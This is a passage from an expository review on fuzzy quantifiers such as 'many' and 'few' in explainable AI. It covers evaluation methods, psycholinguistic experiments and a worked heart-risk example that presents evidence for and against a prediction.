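| M_CX | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

F^A only reduces the defect. For the hundred people who are each tall to degree 0.01, it gives "there is a tall person" a truth of 0.63, while the other five mechanisms give 0.01. As groups grow, F^A's results approach those of the sigma-count.

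Glöckner proved that no mechanism can have every desirable property. With F^MD, "all hard workers are well paid" can differ in truth from "no hard worker is not well paid". M_CX always gives these two sentences the same truth, and vaguer inputs never make its answer more definite, but it is poor at telling cases apart. If the truth of a sentence equals the proportion, M_CX gives 0.5 both for four patients with membership degrees 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and for four with degrees 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. For ranking, Diaz-Hermida and colleagues recommend F^A or F^I, which does not add up small degrees. But F^I can give different degrees of truth to "about ten hard workers are well paid" and "about ten employees are hard workers and well paid".

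The choice of method matters most for sentences about part of a group. Glöckner and Knoll tested the OWA on cloud maps with the sentence "at least 60 percent of Southern Germany are cloudy". It gave 0.1 for a map where the sentence should have been fully true and 0.6 for one where it should have been false. The results depended on clouds outside Southern Germany.

Cascallar-Fuentes and colleagues looked for such differences in ordinary data, using fifteen public datasets with about 100 to 45,000 rows. They generated every possible sentence from their lists of words and ranked them by truth with each method. For sentences of the form "Q of the x are A", they found no significant difference between any two methods in more than 99% of the experiments. For sentences about a subgroup, the sigma-count and GD produced similar rankings in 72% of the experiments. Every other pair did so in fewer than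 half, including the sigma-count and the OWA, at only 19%.

These results suggest that the defect rarely matters when a program summarises a large table in simple sentences, because few tables consist entirely of borderline cases. They are less reassuring for a list of ten items, where several borderline degrees are quite likely. All seven quantifiers tested were rising, so the results don't cover "few". Two methods can also rank sentences in the same order but give them different degrees of truth, which matters if a program prints only sentences above a fixed degree.

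### Many compared with what was expected

All these methods take the function for "many" as given, but the word's meaning changes with the subject. In *Semantic values as latent parameters*, Schöller and Franke (2015) give the examples of a man with many children, who probably has between four and seven, and a basketball team that scored many points in an NBA game, which probably scored 100 or more. They follow the linguist Barbara Partee in distinguishing a cardinal reading, on which "many" means at least a certain number, from a proportional reading, on which it means at least a certain share. These correspond to Zadeh's absolute and relative quantifiers, and neither sets the threshold. Penka, in *One many, many readings*, argues that the readings come from a single word that works like a gradable adjective, which would make "many" much like "tall".

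One proposal for the threshold is that "many" means more than one would expect. The psychologist Herbert Clark suggested that "few" picks out roughly the 25th percentile of the amounts that seem possible in the situation. Fernando and Kamp (1996), in *Expecting Many*, developed the idea formally. In the version that Schöller and Franke use, people have an expectation P about the count, and the word itself contributes only a fixed level θ. "Many" applies to every count from m upwards, where m is the smallest number for which

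P(count ≤ m) > θ.

If people expect a man to eat about 20 burgers a month, "many burgers" might mean more than 27. In a setting where people expect fewer, the same θ might put the limit at 12.

In a hospital, this rule can completely contradict a fixed function. Suppose θ is 0.8 and two departments each have 20 patients. Each patient has a 10% chance of a fever in the eye clinic and a 70% chance on the infection ward. Three patients with a fever then count as "many" in the eye clinic, but the infection ward needs 16. The function many(p) gives three out of 20 a degree of 0 and 15 out of 20 a degree of 1, which is the opposite of the rule's result in each department.

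Expectation alone cannot determine what these words mean, though. With Clark's 25th percentile as the limit for "few", 12 feverish patients out of 20 would count as few on the infection ward. A nurse there might well say that there were few fevers that day, but she would hardly say that few of the patients were feverish, since most of them were. Schöller and Franke apply the rule only to cardinal uses, and this example suggests that it would need changes to work for proportions. *How many manys?* also makes the more general criticism that hardly any theory of these words concretely predicts which features of the context fix their meaning.

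According to *On the Context Dependence of Many* (Hofer, 2015), the linguists' accounts adapt to context but make every sentence either true or false. Zadeh's functions allow degrees of truth but stay the same on every ward. Hofer showed how to derive degrees of truth from one of the context-dependent accounts. A simpler remedy is to apply the membership function to the count's percentile instead of to the proportion. Three fevers in the eye clinic are at the 87th percentile and 15 on the infection ward are at the 76th, so the clinic's three would fit "many" better. The program would then have to define "many" for readers as "more than usual here", because they cannot tell from the sentence which comparison is meant.

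Whichever comparison a program uses, someone has to choose the numbers that define "many" and "few". In *Fuzzy Sets Across the Natural Language Generation Pipeline*, Ramos-Soto, Bugarín and Barro (2016) criticise their own field because researchers who build fuzzy descriptions of data usually define the words themselves, and experts judge only the finished system. They contrast this with a program that writes wind forecasts. Its developers compared texts by five forecasters with the underlying weather data to find out what the forecasters meant by phrases such as "by evening". Readers later preferred the program's forecasts to those written by people. The cut-offs for "many" and "few" could likewise come from experiments on how speakers use the words.

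## How people use "many" and "few"

Experiments can supply the cut-offs for "many" and "few" only if answers are similar across people and methods. Psychologists have been measuring how people interpret such words since at least the 1960s, often with students and more recently with online workers, and have found large differences between people and between methods.

### Measuring a membership function

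Some of the most careful measurements concern words of likelihood. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) tested whether words such as "doubtful" and "likely" have membership functions over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Participants saw two probabilities at a time and indicated how much better a word described one than the other. The curves had sensible shapes and predicted a separate set of judgements. The differences between people were large but stable.

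Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, compared this comparison method with asking for a rating directly. Twenty graduate students looked at spinners with a red and a yellow sector, which represented probabilities without numbers. Each student judged five phrases at six probabilities. For a given student and phrase, the two methods gave curves of similar shape, which hardly changed between sessions a day or two apart. But the direct ratings made the phrases look fuzzier, and Rapoport and colleagues thought the comparisons might be more accurate. Zadeh's rule for "very", which squares each degree of membership, fitted the judgments of only seven of the 20 students.

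Students' curves for the same phrase differed substantially. Other research has found that "likely" can mean any probability from 0.5 to 0.95, depending on the person. Parents and physicians can even disagree about which of two phrases expresses the higher probability. The people who decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, misunderstood the words used to describe the chance that its seals would fail.

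Words of amount are also vague. For Moxey (1986), in *A Psychological Investigation of the Use and Interpretation of English Quantifiers*, 240 students each read that either 30% or 70% of a group had some property, followed by someone's description of the group. They then judged whether the description was truthful. Thirty students judged each combination:

| Description | Truthful for 30% | Truthful for 70% |
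|---|---|---|
| A few | 15 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Quite a few | 22 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Quite a lot | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| A lot | 12 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Most students accepted "quite a few" for either proportion. Each student saw only one description, so none had to choose between phrases. A doctor reading a program's output likewise sees only the sentence it prints.

### Smooth curves and sharp meanings

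People's answers also depend on what they are asked. In *Truth and typicality in the interpretation of quantifiers*, van Tiel and Geurts showed people ten circles, some black and some white, with sentences about how many were black. They asked 120 people whether a sentence was true, and about 220 others to rate how well it described the picture from 1 to 7. The ratings changed gradually with the number of black circles, but the truth judgements changed almost all at once. Fewer than one person in ten accepted "many" for three black circles and more than nine in ten accepted it for six, with substantial disagreement only at four and five.

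For "few", they disagreed substantially only at five circles, so nearly everyone accepted the word for four out of ten. The illustrative function few(p) gives that proportion a degree of 0.25. Yet when Moxey asked readers what proportion a newspaper writer meant by "few", their average answers were 15% and 20% in two stories. A program that follows the truth judgements could therefore print "few" for 40% and leave the reader imagining half that or less. For "many", Moxey's averages were 55% and 59%. Both are almost fully "many" under the illustrative function, but the definition that Wrede and colleagues used excludes them because it starts at 60%.

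A smooth curve of usage does not show that a word's meaning is fuzzy. Van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland (2021), in *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, asked 600 people to describe ten pictures each, with each picture containing 432 red and black circles, by completing the sentence "___ of the circles are red". The frequency of each word changed gradually as the number of red circles rose, and was highest within a limited range.

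They then tried to reproduce these choices with four models. Two models gave each word a sharp threshold, above or below which it is true. The other two gave it a fuzzy set with a peak at a typical number p, so that the word applies to a number t to the degree exp(−((t − p)/d)²), where d sets the width. They paired each kind of meaning with a literal speaker, who prefers true words, in one model and an informative speaker, who also prefers words that help a listener guess the number, in the other. All four models allowed for errors in estimating the number of circles and for some words coming to mind more easily than others. A new group of 200 people supplied descriptions to test the predictions, and another 200 rated the words that the models produced.

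| Meaning of the words | Speaker | Fit to new descriptions (log-likelihood, higher is better) | Rating compared with people's own words (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | Literal | −1717 | −2.25 |
| Fuzzy set | Literal | −1660 | −0.99 |
| Sharp threshold | Informative | −1625 | −0.77 |
| Fuzzy set | Informative | −1675 | −1.41 |

Fuzzy meanings fitted better than sharp ones when the speaker was modelled as literal, but sharp meanings with an informative speaker fitted best. Suppose, as a simplified example, that "many" is true above 40%, "most" above 50% and "almost all" above 90%. A listener who hears "many" then has 60 whole percentages to choose from, compared with 50 for "most" and 10 for "almost all". If a speaker uses each true word in proportion to the listener's chance of guessing the right percentage, the words get weights of 1/60, 1/50 and 1/10. The speaker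 then says "many" every time at 45%, 45% of the time at 70% and only 12% of the time at 95%, although the word is equally true in all three cases.

The experiment shows that a usage curve partly reflects the other words available. If a program has only "many" and "few", it cannot simply copy a curve for "many" from people who could also have said "most". The experiment does not prove that meanings are sharp, since a fuzzy model with different assumptions might fit as well. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* describes a similar debate about words of likelihood. Speakers also differ in how informative they are. Van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland later found that autistic people were slightly less likely than others to choose the most informative expression.

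### Expectations and the size of the group

If "many" means more than expected, as the linguists propose, the same word should suggest different amounts in different situations. Moxey tested this early on with newspaper stories. One group of students expected 66% of guests to enjoy a residents' Christmas party, while another expected a speech to persuade 50% of a conference audience. Other readers then saw a sentence about one of these events containing one of eight phrases. Averaged over the phrases, their estimates were 45% for the party and 43% for the speech, and the difference was not significant.

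*How many manys?* reports a larger experiment with the opposite result. Its 160 participants each read 16 short stories in which the context suggested a high or low number. In one, Ed arrives home hungry or full, finds 12 muffins and eats "many" of them. Participants put "many" at 73% of the total on average when the context suggested a high number, and at 58% when it suggested a low one. With "many of the", the averages were 67% and 58%.

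This is stronger evidence than Moxey's, because each participant answered 16 questions and the contexts differed more sharply, whereas Moxey had only eight readers for each combination of story and phrase. But participants were asked how many muffins they thought Ed ate, so their answers mix the meaning of "many" with their beliefs about hungry people. Moxey had warned that what a word means can differ from what a listener ends up believing, and the doctor's resulting belief matters more for an explanation.

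The size of the group can also affect how people interpret these words. Newstead, Pollard and Riezebos (1987, reported by van Tiel and Geurts) found that "some people" suggested 37% of a group of 12 but only 27% of a group of 10,000. *How many manys?* found no such effect for "many", but its groups differed in size by only a quarter. A program that describes both a list of ten factors and a database of 10,000 patients may therefore need different functions for each.

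Newstead and Coventry found in experiments, reported in *The role of context and functionality in the interpretation of quantifiers*, that people rated the same description of the same number of balls in a bowl differently depending on the size of the balls. Medical factors have no visible size, but some move the prediction much more than others. A reader might well call three large contributions "many" and three tiny ones "few", though none of these experiments tested that.

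### "Few" and "a few"

"Few" and "a few" can describe the same proportion but direct attention to different things. Moxey and Sanford (1998), in *Complement Set Reference and Quantifiers*, illustrate this with members of parliament. After "a few members of parliament were at the meeting", a sentence beginning with "they" is about those who attended. After "few members of parliament were at the meeting", it is often about those who stayed away. Moxey and Sanford report these results from earlier experiments in which people wrote such continuations:

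| Quantifier | About the cases that fit | About the cases that do not fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly all | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Few | 27% | 67% | 6% |
| Not quite all | 13% | 63% | 24% |

The size of the proportion does not explain this pattern, because "not quite all" describes a large one. Moxey and Sanford then gave 257 students one sentence each to continue, using 16 expressions, and afterwards asked them whom they had meant by "they". After "less than 80%", 60% of the continuations were about the people who did not fit the description, compared with none after "at most 80%". The percentages are rough because each expression had about 15 students, but "at most" produced far fewer such continuations than the other expressions overall.

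The words also suggest what the writer expected. In Moxey's party story, readers took both "few" and "a few" to mean 20% of the guests on average. But they thought the writer had expected 62.5% to enjoy the party when the word was "few", and 46% when it was "a few". The evidence that the wording affected this estimate was borderline. After reviewing such research in *Communicating quantities*, Moxey and Sanford (2000) conclude that everyday descriptions of amounts and risks are not neutral.

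Suppose two of the ten factors in a patient's explanation oppose prescribing a drug. "Few factors oppose the drug" probably directs the doctor's attention to the eight that do not, and "a few factors oppose the drug" to the two that do. A doctor checking whether the model is wrong needs to look at those two, so "a few" is more useful to her. A membership function over proportions cannot represent this difference in focus. The experiments measured how people continue a sentence, though, so the effect on a medical decision is a guess.

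### Whether language models use the words as people do

Developers can now ask a language model to write an explanation from a list of contributions, which leaves the choice of "many" or "some" to the model. *VAQUUM* (2025) reports that most earlier tests of quantifiers in models that handle both images and text used exact expressions such as "none", "all" and "more than half". *VAQUUM* also cites a 2024 finding that language models translate words like "probably" and "unlikely" into numbers much as people do.

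*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares the proportions for which people and models use "a few", "some", "many" and "most". The reasoning models generally ordered the words as people do. OpenAI's o4-mini used the four words for successively larger proportions, but GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many", using "some" even where "many" would have fitted. The models also varied between languages in ways that people did not, and missed some of the differences that people showed.

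The middle half of the proportions that people called "many" covered 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for the models. The models used the word more consistently than the group of people did, but a doctor reading their output won't interpret it more narrowly as a result. The exact differences may have changed with newer models. A developer can avoid the problem by calculating the proportion, choosing the word with a fixed rule, and letting the language model write only the rest of the sentence.

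### Adjusting the words or printing the number

One response to this variation is to measure each expert's own membership functions and choose words to match. The best evidence for this approach is Rapoport and colleagues' finding that a person's curves are stable over a few days. The measurement is also manageable, requiring 60 ratings for five phrases. A shortcut might be to ask experts only to put the words in order. When 29 American students each listed seven probability phrases from lowest to highest, phrases at the same position in different lists had similar meanings, even when the words differed.

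But the curves came from experiments with spinners, and a doctor may use "many" differently for risk factors than for spinners or circles. People's use of the words can also shift. In experiments with coloured circles, feedback taught people to call 40% "many", and this also changed how they used "few", even though they had received no feedback on that word. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people who took a quiz on probability phrases sometimes contradicted how they had earlier ordered a pair. Personal settings would also give two doctors different words for the same patient, which would make it harder for them to discuss the case. None of these experiments tested whether adjusting the words to a reader improves her understanding of an explanation.

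The other response, printing the number beside the word, has more direct evidence behind it. American intelligence analysts have a standard that assigns a numerical range to each of seven phrases expressing likelihood. In one experiment, readers' interpretations agreed with the standard 32% of the time when they saw only the phrases, and 66% of the time when the text also gave the ranges in brackets. Putting the ranges in a pop-up note instead did not help substantially.

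A count is easier to print than a probability because the doctor can check "few factors (2 of 10) oppose the drug" against the list. Printing it also takes almost no effort and works for every reader, so it is the better default, though a program could also adjust its words to each reader. The number does not remove the slant of "few", however, so the program's author still has to choose between "few" and "a few". A sigma-count is also hard to print this way. If the factors oppose the drug to various degrees that add up to 2.7, the program has to either print "2.7 of 10", which few doctors would understand, or decide which factors count as opposing it.

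## The case for giving evidence for and against a decision

Some explanation programs leave out the factors that oppose a decision. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a program that explains how a neural network classified an image. It adds up the SHAP contributions of all regions with the same kind of shape, drops every kind whose total does not support the predicted class, and names up to three of the rest. It writes the text using fixed rules, which prevents the invented details that a language model might add. The text matches the numbers, but it does not tell the reader what counted against the prediction.

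Suppose the doctor's software works this way, and the model that estimated her patient's risk at 0.65 uses ten inputs. Six raise the risk from a baseline of 0.40 and four lower it. The software would tell her about the patient's blood pressure (+0.15), age (+0.12) and smoking (+0.10), but not about regular exercise (−0.12), which lowers the risk by as much as age raises it.

### Grounds for disagreeing with a model

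The argument for giving evidence both for and against a decision starts from the observation that good models are sometimes wrong. Rayz and colleagues give the example of David Hilbert, who correctly guessed the answers to most of his 23 famous problems but was wrong about the thirteenth. That is an excellent record for a mathematician, but a similar error rate in criminal convictions would put many innocent people in prison.

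People deal with an expert's mistakes by asking for reasons. *Lecture 1*, a set of course notes on fuzzy methods in explainable AI, gives the example of a radiologist who is unsure of a diagnosis and compares reasons with colleagues. Similarly, an applicant refused a bank loan can ask why, and then either dispute the answer or learn that a longer credit history would help.

A reason is useful because it gives the reader something specific to check. If the doctor knows that the patient ran up the stairs just before the blood pressure reading, she can discount the +0.15, which leaves a risk of about 0.50. If she knows that the patient exaggerates how much they exercise, she can discount the −0.12, which gives about 0.77. Both figures are approximate because changing one input can alter the contributions of the others. If she saw only the supporting reasons, she could find the blood pressure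 error but not the exercise error. Her corrections would therefore nearly always lower the risk, even if the model underestimated it as often as it overestimated it.

### Miller's proposal

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further by proposing that software should usually not recommend anything. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that current explainable AI behaves like Bluster and should behave more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

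Miller's first reason is that people often ignore recommendations they distrust or follow wrong ones, and explanations have often made little difference because people do not engage with them. He attributes this partly to fixation, in which people look for evidence that supports the answer a program has named and neglect the alternatives. Even an explanation of why the program chose A over B gives no reasons why B might be right.

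Miller also argues that recommendations do not fit the way experts think. An expert notices something unexpected, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who stayed open to every possibility did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This finding supports showing opposing evidence, but it is weaker support for withholding a recommendation, because these trainees started from a definite answer. However, they came up with that answer themselves, and people may be less willing to test one that a computer gives them.

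Miller sketches a program for diagnosing skin lesions. Out of seven possible diagnoses, the program highlights the three that are reasonably likely, without indicating which is the most likely. The doctor selects one, for example basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program then lists the lesion's location on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then view the evidence for the other two. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which shows positive and negative evidence for each diagnosis of a skin image.

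With seven possible diagnoses, the doctor needs separate lists of evidence for and against each one, because evidence against one cancer may favour any of the other six conditions. Heart-attack risk has only two outcomes, so evidence against a heart attack is evidence for its absence, and one pair of lists is enough.

Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, and only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. This is weak evidence, because agreeing with a description is easier than using a program that works this way. Miller expects people to avoid the extra effort, and admits that they may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He therefore recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes and enough time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) lists medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable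 fields. But not all medical decisions meet Miller's conditions, since an emergency department makes high-stakes decisions all day with little time for any of them.

### Weight of evidence

Miller's proposal needs a way to measure how strongly a fact counts for or against a hypothesis. A standard measure is the weight of evidence, which goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878 and which the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explaining machine-learning models. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it is

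woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)],

where P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

Their example is a patient with a fever who may have flu. If people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without it, the fever has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A symptom that is half as likely in people with flu has a weight of −0.69 and would cancel the fever's weight if the two symptoms are unrelated both among people with flu and among people without it.

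The weight shows how much to change one's mind but not where to end up. That also depends on how common the illness is:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before the evidence + weight of evidence.

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. If 10% of patients have flu, the odds are 1 to 9. A fever doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If half the patients have flu, the same fever raises the probability from 50% to 67%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues keep the starting odds separate in their explanations because people, including experts, tend to neglect how common a condition is.

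The heart patient's risk rises from 0.40 to 0.65, which multiplies the odds by 2.79, a weight of 1.02. If the starting risk were 5%, the same weight would raise it only to 13%. SHAP contributions on the probability scale would then total 8 percentage points instead of 25, although the evidence is equally strong.

The method can also compare two illnesses, or work through a long list of them in stages. A program might first show why the symptoms suggest a viral rather than a bacterial illness, and then why they suggest flu rather than other viral illnesses. To keep each stage short, it can show only large weights. Good suggested a threshold of 2, which means changing the odds by a factor of about 7.4 if the weights use natural logarithms. This patient's ten factors together change the odds by less than that, so a program for heart risks would need a lower threshold.

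SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs, while the weight of evidence compares how likely the inputs are under each hypothesis. The two are equivalent for some simple models, including logistic regression, but not in general. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses weights of evidence to check whether the contributions from other methods agree with a given hypothesis. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues used weights of evidence to build explanations for Miller's approach and tested the explanations with users.

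### How people balance pros and cons

People listed reasons for and against decisions long before computers existed. In a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin described a method he called "moral algebra". He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, "Pro" and "Con", and filled them in over several days. He then crossed out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides, sometimes one pro against two cons, until he could see which column had more left.

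Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, tested how people weigh pros and cons when they can tell strong reasons from weak ones but cannot put numbers on them. They gave 62 adults 33 choices between exchanges of stamps from an imaginary country. Gaining a rare stamp was a strong pro and losing one was a strong con, while gaining or losing a common stamp was a weak pro or con.

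| Choice | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gain one rare stamp, or gain four common ones | 90% chose the rare stamp |
| Lose one rare stamp, or lose two rare ones and gain four common ones | 86% chose to lose one |
| Swap one rare stamp for another, or do nothing | 3% chose the swap, 34% chose nothing, 35% were indifferent and 28% could not decide |
| Lose one common stamp, or swap one rare stamp for another | 45% chose to lose the common stamp and 38% chose the swap |

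Bonnefon and colleagues tested eight rules against participants' answers. The best one subtracts the number of strong cons from the number of strong pros for each option, and uses the weak ones only to break ties. It predicted 77% of the answers and was the best rule for every participant. Counting all pros and cons equally did poorly because it ranks four common stamps above one rare one.

In the last two rows of the table, a strong con outweighed an equally strong pro for many people. This may be specific to trading, since people tend to value things they own more than things they could get. Bonnefon and colleagues suspect that people generally tend to give extra weight to strong negatives, but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

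Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014) point out in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* that weighing pros against cons requires a common scale of importance. In their example, Lucy can spend part of the summer at her brother's splendid estate with a mildly annoying sister-in-law, or stay at home. A rule that compares pros only with pros and cons only with cons cannot settle the choice, because the estate is better on pros and home is better on cons. Lucy can choose easily because she knows that the estate matters more than the annoyance. The scale also needs a neutral point that separates good from bad, since the best available option may still be bad. Earlier, in *Arguing for Decisions*, Bonet and Geffner proposed a rule-based model for computers in which reasons for and against interact. They intended it for decisions that people find easy to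 explain.

The contributions in a list are all in the same units, and the baseline is the neutral point. A program can therefore sort them into evidence for and against the decision and assess the size of each. The only remaining step is to put the result into words.

### From ten contributions to a sentence

Cohen and colleagues argue that fuzzy methods suit this step because they already link words with numbers. A membership function can be read from word to number or from number to word. A controller uses the function for "small" to work out what an operator's rule requires, and an explanation method can use the same function to decide whether a contribution counts as "small".

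Let membership in "substantial" rise in a straight line from 0 at a size of 0.02 to 1 at 0.10, so that a small change in a contribution has only a small effect on the count. The ten inputs in the invented example then have these degrees:

| Input | Contribution to the risk | Degree of "substantial" |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | +0.15 | 1 |
| Age | +0.12 | 1 |
| Smoking | +0.10 | 1 |
| Total cholesterol | +0.08 | 0.75 |
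| LDL ("bad") cholesterol | +0.08 | 0.75 |
| Takes blood-pressure tablets | +0.06 | 0.5 |
| Exercise | −0.12 | 1 |
| Resting heart rate | −0.10 | 1 |
| Blood sugar | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Weight | −0.04 | 0.25 |

The positive contributions add up to 0.59 and the negative ones to −0.34, so the risk rises by 0.25, from 0.40 to 0.65.

The degrees add up to sigma-counts of 5 for a high risk and 3 against it. Dividing these by the ten inputs gives proportions of 0.5 and 0.3. With the earlier membership functions for "many" and "few", "many for" is true to degree 0.75, "few for" to degree 0, "many against" to degree 0.25 and "few against" to degree 0.5. The GD method of counting would change only the degree of "few for", to 0.125.

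Four Mamdani rules turn these degrees into an overall judgement:

| Rule | Calculation | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|
| Many for and few against: strong support | min(0.75, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Many for and many against: contested | min(0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| Few for and few against: thin evidence | min(0, 0.5) | 0 |
| Few for and many against: opposed | min(0, 0.25) | 0 |

Suppose support is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. "Strong support" rises from 0 at 5 to 1 at 10, and "contested" is a triangle from 2 to 8 with its peak at 5. The program clips "strong support" at 0.5 and "contested" at 0.25, then takes the larger degree at each point. The merged curve rises from 0 at 2 to 0.25 at 2.75, stays there until 6.25, rises to 0.5 at 7.5 and stays there until 10. To get a single number, the program finds the curve's centre of gravity by dividing its integral weighted by the level of support, 18.36,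 by its area, 2.69, which gives 6.83.

The evidence against affects the score considerably. If only the rule for strong support had fired, at the same 0.5, the score would be 8.06. The choice of AND operator has much less effect, since using the product instead of the minimum gives 6.79. With the minimum, the program can also report that support is strong only to degree 0.5 because "few against" is only half true.

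A score of 6.83 would be a poor thing to show the doctor, partly because these rules can never produce a score above 8.33. She could read this instead:

> The estimated risk is 65%, compared with 40% for the average patient. Many factors (6 of 10) raise it, most of all blood pressure, which adds 15 points. A few (3 of 10) lower it, most of all exercise, which subtracts 12 points. The evidence for a high risk is fairly strong but partly contested.

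The program uses "a few" instead of "few" so that the doctor looks at the factors that lower the risk. The printed counts include only factors that are "substantial" to a degree of at least 0.5, which leaves out the patient's weight. If the program printed the sigma-count of 5, the doctor would find six factors in the list and wonder which one was missing.

Miller would probably object to the last sentence, because it tells the doctor how to judge the evidence before she has looked at it. The program could leave the sentence out, or show it only after she has made her own estimate. If the program left it out, the explanation would need only the membership functions for "substantial", "many" and "few", not the four rules.

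### The same risk from a single factor

Suppose another patient also has a risk of 0.65, but blood pressure contributes +0.25 and the other nine inputs contribute nothing. The sigma-counts are 1 for and 0 against, so "few for" and "few against" are both fully true. The rule for thin evidence fires at 1 and the other three do not fire. The doctor would read that one factor raises the risk by 25 points, none lowers it, and the evidence is thin.

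The difference matters if the blood pressure reading is wrong. Without that reading, this patient's estimated risk falls to the baseline of 0.40, while that of the patient with ten contributions falls only to about 0.50. A net score of 0.65 does not show that one estimate depends more on the reading than the other.

"Thin evidence" is hard to place on the scale from 0 to 10. It gives no clear support either way, so it naturally belongs around 5, where "contested" already peaks. A patient with hardly any evidence would then get the same score as a patient with a lot of evidence on both sides. This is another reason to give the doctor the words instead of the number.

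### When one factor is enough

Calling the second patient's evidence thin can be a serious mistake. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes how clinicians use established rules to diagnose some diseases from critical symptoms alone, and collect more evidence only when these symptoms are absent. If a patient has such a symptom, nine irrelevant inputs do not weaken the evidence. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also considered one strong reason better than four weak ones.

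The fuzzy count cannot reflect this because every contribution of 0.10 or more has degree 1. It also fails to distinguish very different cases. Suppose ten inputs each raise the patient's risk by 0.025, so that it is again 0.65. Each is "substantial" only to degree 0.0625, so the proportion is also 0.0625 and "thin evidence" again fires fully, even though all ten factors agree and an error in any one of them would hardly change the risk.

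Raising the upper limit for "substantial" would not help, because a count of factors does not measure their total strength. The program can report the totals separately, as in "six factors add 59 points and four take away 34". It can also include a rule for large single factors, so that the second patient's explanation reads "the increase depends entirely on blood pressure". This is more accurate than "the evidence is thin" and shows the doctor what to check. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the count alone, but not a reason to avoid showing both sides.

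### Baselines and causes

Because contributions depend on the baseline, a different comparison group can completely change the wording of the explanation. Suppose the software compares the patient with those of a heart clinic, whose average risk is 0.70, and each of the ten contributions falls by 0.03. They now add up to −0.05, and the patient's risk is still 0.65. The sigma-counts change from 5 and 3 to 3.4 and 3.6. All four rules now fire at similar strengths, with "opposed" at 0.41 and the others at 0.34, so there is no good reason to print any of their conclusions.

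Both explanations are right, because the patient's risk is high for the general population and slightly low for the clinic. Printing "many factors raise the risk" without naming the comparison group would be a mistake. For a treatment decision, a more useful baseline might be patients for whom doctors find the decision difficult, since the two lists would then show what sways the decision for this patient. The weight of evidence depends less on the choice of baseline because it compares patients who have a heart attack with patients who do not, and keeps the overall frequency of heart attacks separate. But someone must still choose the population from which the probabilities come.

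Contributions also describe how the model uses its inputs, not what causes heart attacks. Taking blood-pressure tablets raises this patient's predicted risk by 0.06, presumably because people who take them tend to have had high blood pressure. A doctor would not conclude that stopping the tablets would lower the risk, but she might make that kind of mistake with a less familiar input.

A factor that raises the risk of a heart attack can count both for and against prescribing the drug. Age, for example, favours treatment because it raises the risk, but it may also make side effects more likely. The model predicts only heart attacks, so its list includes age only as a reason in favour. Dubois and colleagues would enter such a factor twice, as a pro and as a con. The program cannot do this without information about side effects, so its sentence should use the words "raise the risk" rather than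 "support the drug".

### Counting related inputs twice

Total cholesterol includes LDL cholesterol, so a patient who has a high value for one usually has a high value for the other. SHAP divides the credit between them, and the contributions still add up correctly, but counting the factors counts one fact about the patient twice. The same is true of exercise and resting heart rate, since people who exercise regularly tend to have a slower pulse.

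Combining related inputs changes the result considerably, even if the program simply adds their contributions:

| Inputs combined | Factors | Sigma-counts for and against | Strong support | Contested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.83 |
| The two cholesterol values | 9 | 4.5 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 6.45 |
| Exercise and heart rate | 9 | 5 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 7.89 |
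| Both pairs | 8 | 4.5 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 7.48 |

The patient's risk is 0.65 in every row. A developer could make the evidence look stronger or weaker just by choosing which inputs to combine.

Grouping before counting is still the best remedy, provided that a domain expert sets the groups before seeing any results. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest groups of related symptoms, and *MorphoSHAP* combines image regions by shape. But adding up the contributions within a group can hide a disagreement. If one region contributes +0.20 and another of the same shape contributes −0.18, the reader sees only a total of +0.02.

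The weight of evidence has a more exact solution in principle. For two pieces of evidence, the total weight is

woe(h : e₁) + log [P(e₂ | e₁, h) / P(e₂ | e₁, not h)],

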